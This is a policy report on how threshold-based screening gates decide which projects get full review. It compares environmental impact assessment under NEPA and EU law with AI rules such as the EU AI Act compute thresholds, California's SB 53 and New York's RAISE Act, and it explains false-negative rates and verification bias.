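# How threshold screening in AI risk reviews misses dangerous projects

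## What is a screening gate, and how does environmental review use one?

A screening gate is the first and cheapest check in a review system. Officials use it to decide which projects need a full review and which can go ahead without one. In AI governance, the project may be a new model, a product that runs on a model, a deployment or an update, and the full review is a detailed safety assessment. In environmental law, the project may be a dam, a road or a housing estate. Governments have screened building projects for environmental harm since the 1970s, so there is a long record of how such gates work.

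*Environment Impact Assessment Traffic Lights Study* (McCormack, 2022), prepared for Ireland's housing department, examines a simple gate in Irish housing law. A developer who wants to build more than 500 homes must submit an environmental impact assessment report, the core document of a full review. At 500 homes or fewer, the planning authority screens the application and decides whether the estate needs a report. The 500 figure is a threshold, a value of a measured quantity above which the law requires a full review. The number of homes is a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the risk itself. Planners worry about sewage, traffic, flooding and lost habitat, which they can't read off an application form the way they can the number of homes. The proxy works to the extent that bigger estates do more harm, and it fails when a small estate would do serious harm because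 of its location, such as beside a wetland.

A gate can fail in two directions. It can let a dangerous project pass without full review, which is a false negative, or it can send a harmless project to a review that finds nothing. Some invented numbers help here. Suppose 1,000 projects arrive in a year and 50 of them are dangerous. Officials send 100 to full review, and 40 of those 100 are dangerous. The other 900 go ahead, and 10 of them are dangerous. Two different rates describe this result:

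- The false-negative rate is the share of all dangerous projects that the gate lets pass: 10 out of 50, or 20%.
- The false-omission rate is the share of screened-out projects that are in fact dangerous: 10 out of 900, or about 1.1%.

An agency could truthfully report that about 99% of the projects it cleared without review were harmless, even if it had missed one dangerous project in five. False positives are easier to notice, because a developer whose harmless project sits in review for a year complains. A false negative creates no review file, so the agency has to audit projects that nobody reviewed to measure its miss rate.

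Reviewing every project in full would be expensive. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides figures for a rough estimate. The Department of Energy paid its contractors a median of $1.4 million for each full environmental impact statement between 2003 and 2012. In fiscal years 2008 to 2012, the department logged 9,060 environmental reviews of all kinds. Full statements for all of them, at the median price, would have cost about $12.7 billion. That figure is surely too high, since statements for minor projects such as repainting a warehouse would be short, but even a tenth of it is a lot of money to spend mostly on harmless projects. The same specialists would also have many times more files to review, so they would read each one less carefully, including those for dangerous projects.

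Any system with more projects than reviewers needs a gate, and officials must decide where to set its threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous projects but also more harmless ones, and raising it catches fewer of both. To miss fewer dangerous projects while also flagging fewer harmless ones, officials need a better proxy or a closer look at each project, and the closer look also costs money.

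### Three levels of review in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires US federal agencies to consider environmental effects before they act. It covers what agencies build themselves and private projects that need federal money, land or a permit, such as a pipeline across public land. NEPA itself does not stop an agency from approving a project that the review finds would be seriously harmful.

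There are three levels of review, and GAO drew the route through them as a flow chart:

1. An official checks whether a categorical exclusion covers the project. This is a class of projects that the agency has exempted in advance because its members normally do little harm.
2. If an exclusion applies, the official looks for extraordinary circumstances, which are features of a single project that can cancel its exclusion. If there are none, the project needs no further analysis.
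3. If no exclusion applies and the agency already expects significant effects, it prepares an environmental impact statement. This is the full review.
4. In the remaining cases the agency writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study of whether the effects would be significant. It ends either in a "finding of no significant impact", which closes the matter, or in a full statement.

NEPA therefore has two gates in a row. The first is a quick check against a list, and the second is a moderately deep study of projects that the list doesn't settle. An exclusion takes only days or weeks, according to *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), an analysis for the non-profit Clean Air Task Force. The statutory limit is one year for an assessment and, in ordinary cases, two years for a full statement.

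The share of projects that leave at the first gate is hard to determine because many agencies don't routinely count their exclusions. The usual figure is an estimate by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, based on what agencies tell it. The estimate GAO published in April 2014 was about 95% exclusions, less than 5% assessments and less than 1% full statements. The most recent official version is in the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), which puts exclusions at over 95%. Actual counts exist for some agencies and sectors.

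| Reviews covered | Exclusions | Assessments | Full statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal agencies, CEQ estimate (GAO) | about 95% | under 5% | under 1% |
| Department of Energy, 9,060 reviews, 2008–2012 (GAO) | 95% | 2.6% | 2.4%, including supplement analyses |
| Forest Service, 14,574 reviews, 2008–2012 (GAO) | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Energy projects, about 32,000 reviews, mostly 2000–2025 (Zapatka and Landau) | 91% | 9% together with full statements | |

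Officials at the Department of Energy and the Forest Service told GAO that their figures probably understate exclusions because their systems don't record some routine ones. The energy archive is also incomplete, with little from the Army Corps of Engineers or the Forest Service. In every count, though, most federal projects go no further than the list.

A high exclusion rate need not be alarming. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal government's land, has exclusions for snow fences and nesting platforms for wild birds, and each of these counts as one decision, just as a major pipeline does. Zapatka and Landau also found that larger solar projects were more likely to get a closer review than smaller ones, which is how a gate should work. But a high exclusion rate shows only how much work the gate saves, not whether the right projects are going through it, and Zapatka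 and Landau caution against treating heavy use of exclusions as a success in itself.

### How agencies write an exclusion

*Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions*, a memorandum by CEQ's chairman (Scarlett, 2026), sets out the current procedure. The agency first compiles a "substantiation record", the evidence that projects of this type normally have no significant effect. It then consults CEQ, typically for 30 days, and publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. NEPA does not require the agency to ask for public comment.

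The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement laboratory that took on a large semiconductor programme in 2022, proposed 18 categorical exclusions in its draft *Record of Substantiation of Proposed New National Environmental Policy Act Categorical Exclusions*. They range from window washing and lawn mowing to indoor laboratory research, and many have limits that act as thresholds. The exclusion for new buildings applies only if construction disturbs no more than one acre, all of it already disturbed by earlier work. The exclusion for laboratory research leaves out demonstration projects, which test whether a technology would be viable at commercial scale.

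CEQ interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not", and Scarlett attaches no percentage to it. On that reading, a class in which one project in ten did serious damage could arguably still qualify. The test depends on how often harm occurs in the class and sets no separate limit on how bad the worst case may be. Some false negatives are therefore expected by design, and the check for extraordinary circumstances has to catch them.

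The evidence for an exclusion is also weaker than it looks. An agency can justify one by citing earlier environmental assessments that all ended in a finding of no significant impact. Those findings are forecasts, made before anyone built anything. Scarlett allows agencies to add data on what happened afterwards but does not require it. If the earlier assessments missed some kind of harm, the exclusion will miss it too, and nobody will write the later assessments that might have revealed it. Agencies may also rely on expert judgement, published research or another agency's exclusion for similar projects.

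An agency can adopt an exclusion from another agency's list. CEQ's search tool contains more than 2,000 exclusions from over 80 agencies. If the original agency later withdraws an exclusion, the adopting agency may keep using it as long as the reasoning behind it remains valid. Congress can also write exclusions into law. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the "normally" test doesn't apply to these exclusions, and they may stay in force even if the projects they cover turn out to do significant harm.

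An extraordinary circumstance, which might be a wetland or a threatened species on the site, can prevent a project from being excluded. In GAO's 2014 flow chart, finding one sent the project on to an environmental assessment. Scarlett's memorandum gives officials more discretion. An extraordinary circumstance does not by itself block the exclusion unless the agency's own procedures require that. Officials may keep the exclusion if they judge significant harm unlikely, or if the developer changes the project to avoid it, and they should briefly document why. They also decide mostly from information they already have. Under the law in FindLaw's *Procedure for determination of level of review*, an agency choosing between an assessment and a full statement may use any reliable data source. It need not commission new research unless that research is essential to a reasoned choice and reasonable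 in cost and time. This saves time and money, but it also means that screening is unlikely to reveal a danger nobody has studied yet.

### The law since 2023

For most of NEPA's history, exclusions were based on regulations CEQ issued in 1978. Congress added exclusions to the statute itself in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023, which also let agencies adopt one another's. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order underlying CEQ's regulations, and CEQ concluded that it might lack authority to bind other agencies without the order. It withdrew all its NEPA rules effective 11 April 2025 and confirmed the decision in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). The statute still applies, but each agency now follows its own procedures, and many rewrote theirs in mid-2025.

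Outside checks on those procedures have weakened over the same period. No federal body can enforce NEPA, so opponents of a project usually have to sue. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to give "substantial deference" to agencies' reasonable conclusions.

Building on this, Scarlett's memorandum of 9 April 2026 tells agencies to consider in every case whether an exclusion applies before they begin an assessment or a full statement. The White House's *CEQ Issues Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* calls this approach "CE-first". GAO's 2014 chart already starts with the same question, but the push to enlarge the list of exclusions is newer. The memorandum says agencies should search their past assessments for material for new exclusions and adopt other agencies' exclusions where they fit. It does not have the force of law.

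In November 2026 the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would narrow the range of federal actions that NEPA covers. According to Johansson (2026), in *BAAJA and NEPA*, it would also create exclusions for certain gas pipeline activities, geothermal tests and small infrastructure repairs under $10 million. Johansson could not confirm as of 3 December that the bill had become law. The $10 million limit would be another proxy, and not obviously a good one, because the cost of a repair is a poor measure of its environmental effects.

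### The European model

European countries start from lists of project types. Under the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2014), the full review is an environmental impact assessment (EIA), and countries use two annexes to determine which projects need one.

Annex I lists the projects that always need an assessment. Some, such as nuclear power stations, are included whatever their size. Others are included only if they meet a threshold: thermal power stations of 300 megawatts or more, airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres, dams that hold back more than 10 million cubic metres of water, and poultry farms with more than 85,000 places for broilers. Annex II lists projects that might need an assessment, among them wind farms, shopping centres, theme parks and smaller dams. For these, each member state chooses whether to use thresholds, case-by-case screening (judging each project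 against listed criteria) or both.

The criteria are in Annex III, and states must take them into account even when they set a numerical threshold. The first group covers the project itself, including its size, its accident risk and its combination with other projects nearby. The second covers the location, such as whether the site is a wetland, a nature reserve or a densely populated area. The third covers the likely impact, including its probability, extent and reversibility. A threshold alone usually captures only the project's size.

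When a project needs screening, the developer supplies the information and the authority normally has 90 days to decide. The authority must publish its decision with the main reasons, even when it decides that no assessment is necessary. Each screened-out project therefore leaves a short public explanation, which helps anyone looking for false negatives later. Disclosure is less consistent in the United States, where agencies need not tell the public each time they use an exclusion adopted from another agency. Zapatka and Landau recommend that all agencies publish their exclusion decisions.

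Many member states combine an upper and a lower threshold in what the European Commission's *On the Application and Effectiveness of the EIA Directive*, a survey from the early 2000s, describes as a "traffic light" approach. Above the upper threshold an assessment is compulsory (red). Below the lower one it is never required (green). In between, officials look at the individual case (amber). An amendment in 2014 expressly allowed states to set a lower threshold below which even screening is unnecessary. The rules for housing that McCormack compared in 2022 show how differently governments can draw the lines:

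| Place | Green: no screening | Amber: officials screen | Red: assessment compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | no exempt size | up to 500 homes | above 500 homes |
| England and Wales | up to 150 homes and 5 hectares | above either limit | no size limit |
| Scotland and Northern Ireland | up to 0.5 hectares | above 0.5 hectares | no size limit |
| Slovenia | up to 2 hectares | 2 to 10 hectares | above 10 hectares |

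The area at which housing becomes worrying is unlikely to be four times as large in Slovenia as in Scotland. The Commission's survey had already found very large differences between thresholds across the EU, but it did not investigate what justified them.

McCormack's study is a rare attempt to derive a threshold from data. Ireland had no green zone for housing, and the department wanted to know whether it could safely create one. Researchers at University College Dublin used software to extract the number of homes from thousands of planning files and check whether each contained an assessment report. Among 1,292 large housing schemes, fewer than 10% had a report in every size band below 275 homes except one, which reached 11%. Among 3,065 applications to local authorities, only 27 files in the bands below 250 homes contained a report. McCormack recommended a lower threshold of 250 homes.

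In some of the exceptions, developers had submitted a report voluntarily, to be safe or to save time. In others, the estate was modest but neighbouring developments pushed the combined total above 500. Because of these exceptions, McCormack recommended a call-in power, which would let the authority demand a full review of a project below the threshold.

McCormack's count of reports has the same weakness as the American exclusions. A missing report shows only that nobody demanded or volunteered one. If planners had for years approved harmful estates of 200 homes without reports, those estates would have appeared in the data as evidence that estates of that size are fine.

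### From dams to AI models

Much of this system could work for AI. A regulator could list projects that always get a full review and others to screen, exempt routine classes except in unusual cases, and retain a call-in power. The two errors mean the same thing in both fields. The setting where people use a model is a fair counterpart to a project's location, since the same model can do different harm as a writing aid than as a controller in a power grid. Officials in both fields also depend on the developer for most of what they know about a project.

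An engineer can check a dam against the threshold of 10 million cubic metres before construction starts, by calculating the reservoir's volume from the drawings and a survey of the valley. The capacity then stays roughly the same for decades. Raising the wall takes visible construction work, which the directive treats as a project in its own right.

Developers can't determine a model's abilities from its design, and learn about them largely by testing the model once it exists. Even then, a test can fail to reveal an ability that the model has. After the review, abilities can also grow through further training, better prompting or access to new tools, without any visible change. The number that most resembles a reservoir's volume is training compute, the count of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A developer can estimate it in advance, and it is hard to dispute afterwards. But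 it measures what went into the model rather than what the model can do.

Categorical exclusions work poorly for AI for a related reason. An agency can say that resurfacing a road normally does little harm because it has half a century of experience with such work, and next year's job will be like last year's. A class of AI models may have a history of only months, and its next member may be more capable than every earlier one. There is also less time to correct a screening mistake. Environmental screening happens before construction, and if it goes wrong the owner can still stop building or drain the reservoir. An AI model may already be in use inside the company that trained it before anyone outside screens it. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, no one can recall the copies.

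## Which gates now decide which AI projects get a full safety review?

No government in late 2026 sends all AI projects through a single gate. A company that trains a model in California and sells it to a European welfare office may face several, based on how much computing went into the model, what the model can do, or what people will use it for. At most of these gates, the company measures its own project and decides whether it meets the threshold, whereas under European environmental law officials make the screening decision. The company also does most of the full review itself. It tests the model, writes up the results, and publishes them or sends them to an official.

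### How a developer counts training compute

Four laws in Europe and the United States set thresholds for training compute. Only developers have the figures needed to calculate how much they used, so they do the calculation themselves, usually in one of two ways.

One way to estimate the computation used in training is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data, this comes to 4.8×10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

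The other way to calculate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the operations each chip actually performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. With 20,000 chips that each sustain 4×10¹⁴ operations per second, a company would reach 5×10²⁵ FLOP in about 72 days. A company can use either method to work out before training which laws will apply.

### The European Union's line for models

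The EU's AI Act sets two thresholds for models. A model trained with more than roughly 10²³ FLOP that can generate text, audio, images or video generally counts as "general-purpose", according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Its provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market, then has documentation and transparency duties.

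The upper line is a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission also expects providers who follow its code of practice to submit a safety framework and a report on the model. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

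A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the Commission's guidelines, explains that the provider bears the burden of proof. The note adds that the provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. This early notification is one of the few cases where an AI gate applies almost as early as environmental screening.

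The Commission can also give systemic-risk status to a model below the compute threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes designation by the Commission as the second of two routes to that status, and a designated provider can later ask for a reassessment. This call-in power is the Act's main protection against a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but it works only if officials learn about the model and recognise the danger.

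The guidelines also cover distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model may need very little compute of its own, but the Commission counts the original model's compute as well, so a distilled version of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models (broad, adaptable ones) trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This threshold is ten times the European one. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025).

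A developer that crosses the threshold takes on fairly light duties. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model, listing the release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. None of these items is a safety assessment. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

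The heavier duties depend on a second threshold and apply only to a "large frontier developer", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It must also summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both thresholds, and that outside analysts estimated at the time that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold.

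A company with modest revenue could therefore train a model well past 10²⁶ FLOP and be required to publish little more than a product description. The legislators acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. They said they kept the scope narrow to avoid burdening smaller companies.

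A company over both thresholds still faces another gate, which it designs itself. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets the developer set them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify their claims. The approach makes some sense because the companies hold much of the expertise, but it gives officials more to verify about a model above the developer's threshold than about one just below it.

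Regulators may have no information about a model below the threshold. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to do their own "threshold analysis" and keep it up to date. California has no registration requirement, so a company that concludes it is outside the law does not have to tell anyone or show its calculations. The law encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

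From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Those criteria favour a plain number such as compute. The legislature would have to change the law to adopt any recommendation.

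New York and Illinois have copied the California thresholds almost exactly. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The original version was broader. It defined large developers by compute, but an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also covered distilled models, which the final version leaves out, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. New York and the EU now take opposite approaches to distilled models.

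New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, filed with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. These filings will give officials a list of the companies they regulate, except for those that decided they were exempt.

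Illinois has the most demanding law, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026. Large developers must start filing disclosure statements in January 2027, and from 2028 they must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such audit requirement in the country. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and has working internal controls. This could expose a company that ignores its own framework, but it would not reveal a dangerous model below 10²⁶ FLOP, because the audit excludes models below that threshold.

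Since the three thresholds are materially identical, a model that falls below one will fall below the others, so a second or third state's law adds little protection against false negatives. The state laws also do not cover most of the companies that deploy models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law.

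### The federal framework

The US federal government selects models for testing by their abilities. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that asks for testing of models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and officials completed the framework for this in August. In principle, ability is a better measure than compute because it is much closer to the harm that officials worry about. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it qualifies for this testing, and the developer presumably runs that first test.

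Officials have not made public how they decide that a model's cyber abilities count as state of the art. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported for the technology newspaper DIGITIMES that the White House had no plans to release the framework. The review is supposed to be voluntary, and open-weight models from US companies are reportedly exempt. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still withholding the framework.

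"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. According to a Lawfare analysis of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the order seeks government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Its competitor OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials therefore have something like a call-in power, but without published criteria, so developers can't predict when they will use it and outsiders can't tell which models they considered and let pass.

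### The European list of high-risk uses

Another gate in the AI Act depends on the intended purpose of an AI system, meaning a product built from a model, rather than on compute. Annex III of the Act lists uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the summary in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system intended for a listed use is normally "high-risk". So is a system that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products that need a third-party check. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and assess whether the system conforms to the rules.

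The provider classifies its own system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call this a self-assessment, which national market surveillance authorities supervise. Intended purpose means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider could leave out a risky use, and the Commission tries to prevent this. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The guidelines are still a draft and would not bind the courts even in final form.

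A provider whose system does fall under Annex III has one more way out. Article 6(3) lets it declare that the system is not high-risk after all, if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment.
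- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

This exemption is close to a categorical exclusion, except that the applicant applies it. It also has a counterpart to extraordinary circumstances. According to a compliance guide from Burns Media, the exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate them. The law firm Cuatrecasas says the Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly. The exemption also fails if the system is part of a larger one whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about someone. Human intervention does not by itself take a listed use out of the high-risk class, according to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard.

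A provider that exempts itself must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act, but the Parliament and the Council refused, according to Cooley. The adopted omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deletes two items from the registration form, including the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. The entry still names the condition that the provider relies on for its exemption.

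Even in this reduced form, the database will list screened-out projects, which is unusual among AI gates. An auditor would need such a list to estimate a false-omission rate. The list won't be complete, because a provider that decides its system falls outside Annex III altogether doesn't have to register it.

The omnibus also postponed the whole gate. The rules for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products start on 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and if one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Exempt systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

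Two smaller changes in the omnibus also affect which projects get through the gates. It narrows the meaning of "safety component", so a function that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people or property. It also expands the AI Office's role, giving it exclusive responsibility for supervising systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley lists exceptions, such as law enforcement and finance, where national authorities stay in charge.

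The Commission must review the list of uses in Annex III every year and can add to it. A harmful use that nobody thought of doesn't get a full safety review until the Commission adds it.

### Gates for governments' own systems

Some governments screen the AI that their own departments want to use. In Australia, an assessing officer inside each agency rates a list of risks for the project. If every risk is low, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome* lets the assessing officer recommend skipping the full assessment, and an approving officer reviews the reasoning and agrees or disagrees. If any risk is medium or higher, the assessing officer must complete the full assessment, change the project until every rating is low, or drop it.

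The Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, guidance for an earlier pilot, explains how staff rate risks. For each risk, they judge how likely it is and how bad it would be, look up the combination in a matrix, and explain the result in about 200 words. They should consult experts, consider groups that the system might treat unfairly, and choose the higher rating when in doubt. This process screens projects case by case, and the second signature is a check that the American state laws lack at the screening stage. Its weakness is that both officers work for the agency that wants the system. Staff in the pilot also had to take planned safeguards into account, so they could rate a risk low because of a control that nobody had built yet.

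American federal agencies similarly decide whether a use of AI is "high-impact" under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. High-impact uses need pre-deployment testing and an impact assessment. Agencies mostly just list other uses in their yearly inventories.

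Canada uses four levels of review rather than a single cutoff. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score determines the system's level. Higher levels carry more duties, but the department publishes its results even at the lowest level. The department answers the questions itself, and good answers about safeguards can reduce the score.

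| Gate | What it measures | Who measures | Who decides | What remains below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for models | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Provider | Provider notifies; Commission rules on rebuttals and can designate | Documentation and transparency, from about 10²³ FLOP |
| California | 10²⁶ FLOP, then $500 million revenue | Developer | Developer | Above the compute line only: transparency and incident reports. Below it: nothing |
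| New York (from 2027), Illinois (2027–28) | Same as California | Developer | Developer | Much the same as California |
| US federal framework | Cyber abilities | Not public | Not public; officially voluntary | No known duties |
| EU high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Intended purpose | Provider | Provider; authorities can check | Registration and a documented assessment for Article 6(3) cases |
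| Australian government | Likelihood and severity of listed risks | Assessing officer | Approving officer | No full assessment |
| US federal agencies | Effect on rights or safety | Agency | Agency | Entry in the inventory |
| Canadian government | Questionnaire score | Department | Score sets the level | Published results |

### One model at several gates

Suppose an American company with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 5×10²⁵ FLOP. A contractor uses it to build a system that ranks disability benefit claims by how likely they are to be valid. Caseworkers at a welfare office start at the top of the list, so a claimant whom the model wrongly places near the bottom may wait months for money.

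The model is at five times the EU threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and carry out the evaluations for systemic risk, unless it can rebut the presumption. That review concerns large-scale dangers from the model itself, so it is unlikely to cover disability claims in one country's welfare office.

In California, the same model is at half the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so SB 53 requires nothing for it. It would take another 5×10²⁵ FLOP of further training to reach the threshold. The company's revenue makes no difference, because only a developer of a frontier model can be a large frontier developer. If the company also has a model above the threshold, it needs a framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. The result will be the same in New York and Illinois once their laws apply. Under the federal framework, the result depends on how good the model is at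 hacking, and the benefit claims have no effect.

The EU's use-based gate is the one that should catch the ranking system, since its list includes access to public benefits. The contractor might claim the exemption for preparatory work by arguing that a caseworker makes every decision. That argument looks weak because the ranking affects who gets an answer and when, and a system that uses personal data to judge the validity of someone's claim is very probably profiling them. The exemption would probably apply if the contractor used the model only to sort incoming forms by type of benefit.

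The welfare office might also skip the contractor and give the job to a general-purpose assistant it already has. If the assistant was not previously classed as high-risk, the office takes on the provider's duties by changing the assistant's purpose, perhaps without realising it.

The starting date matters just as much. The high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. If the ranking system goes into use before then, in June 2027, its provider and the office have until August 2030 to comply, because the system serves a public authority, as long as nobody changes its design significantly. The system could rank claims for more than three years before anyone has to review it. If the office starts using it in January 2028 instead, the review has to happen before the system goes into use.

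If an Australian agency wanted the same system, an officer's risk ratings would determine whether it needed a full assessment. An honest officer could hardly rate every risk as low when a mistake delays payments to disabled people, so the project should go to full assessment. The officer could also narrow the project, for example by having the model flag only claims with missing documents. If every rating was then low and the approving officer agreed, the agency could go ahead without a full assessment.

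## How many harmful projects does environmental screening miss?

Most of the AI gates are too new to have a record of misses. Environmental agencies have screened projects for about half a century, and they seldom know their miss rate either. Officials look closely only at the projects they send to full review, so they rarely learn which of the others they should have sent too.

Suppose officials screen 1,000 projects, 20 of which are dangerous. They send 60 to full review, including 12 of the dangerous ones.

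| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to full review | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Screened out | 8 | 932 | 940 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The screen misses 8 dangerous projects, which are 0.85% of the 940 projects screened out (the false-omission rate) and 40% of all 20 dangerous projects (the false-negative rate).

A developers' association could tell a parliament that more than 99% of the projects that skipped review were harmless, and that 80% of the full reviews were of harmless projects. A conservation group could tell it that screening missed two in five dangerous projects. All three figures are correct. A neighbour can use the association's first figure to judge how worried to be about a particular project that skipped review. The conservation group's figure matters more for judging screening, because it measures the share of dangerous projects that screening lets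 through.

A short formula connects the two rates:

false-negative rate = false-omission rate × (share of projects screened out ÷ share of projects that are dangerous)

The share of harmful projects that screening misses equals the false-omission rate (the share of screened-out projects that are harmful) times the share of projects screened out, divided by the share of all projects that are harmful. Here that is 0.85% × (94% ÷ 2%), or 40%. The false-omission rate is multiplied by 47, and this multiplier grows as harmful projects get rarer. A screen for rare harms can therefore have a very low false-omission rate and still miss a large share of harmful projects.

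### Verification bias

The officials in this example have only the first row of the table and the total of the second. As far as they know, there were 12 dangerous projects, all 12 went to full review, and the miss rate is zero. If one of the eight dangerous projects that didn't get full review later poisons a river and makes the news, the known miss rate rises to one in 13, or about 8%, while the true rate is still 40%.

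Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when the result of a cheap test determines who gets the expensive test that would confirm it. Cronin and Vickers work through an invented cancer screening programme in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008). Doctors scan 500 patients, and 100 of the scans look abnormal. Of those 100 patients, 75 agree to a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients whose scans look normal, 40 have a biopsy anyway, which finds cancer in 5.

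Among patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three quarters of the patients it flagged had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of the others. Scaling up these results to all 500 patients gives an estimated 117 cancers, of which the scan caught about 67, or 57%. The estimated miss rate is therefore 43%, compared with 9% among biopsied patients.

The correction works only if the 40 patients are typical of the 400, and even then a few cases can change the result substantially. If the 40 had included two cancers instead of five, the corrected catch rate would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. In a study of a test for cervical cancer, 122 of 435 women had the confirming examination, and the researchers reported that the test caught every case. A single missed case among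 the women examined would have cut the corrected figure to 70%. Any agency with few known misses has the same problem, so an audit of screened-out projects needs a large sample.

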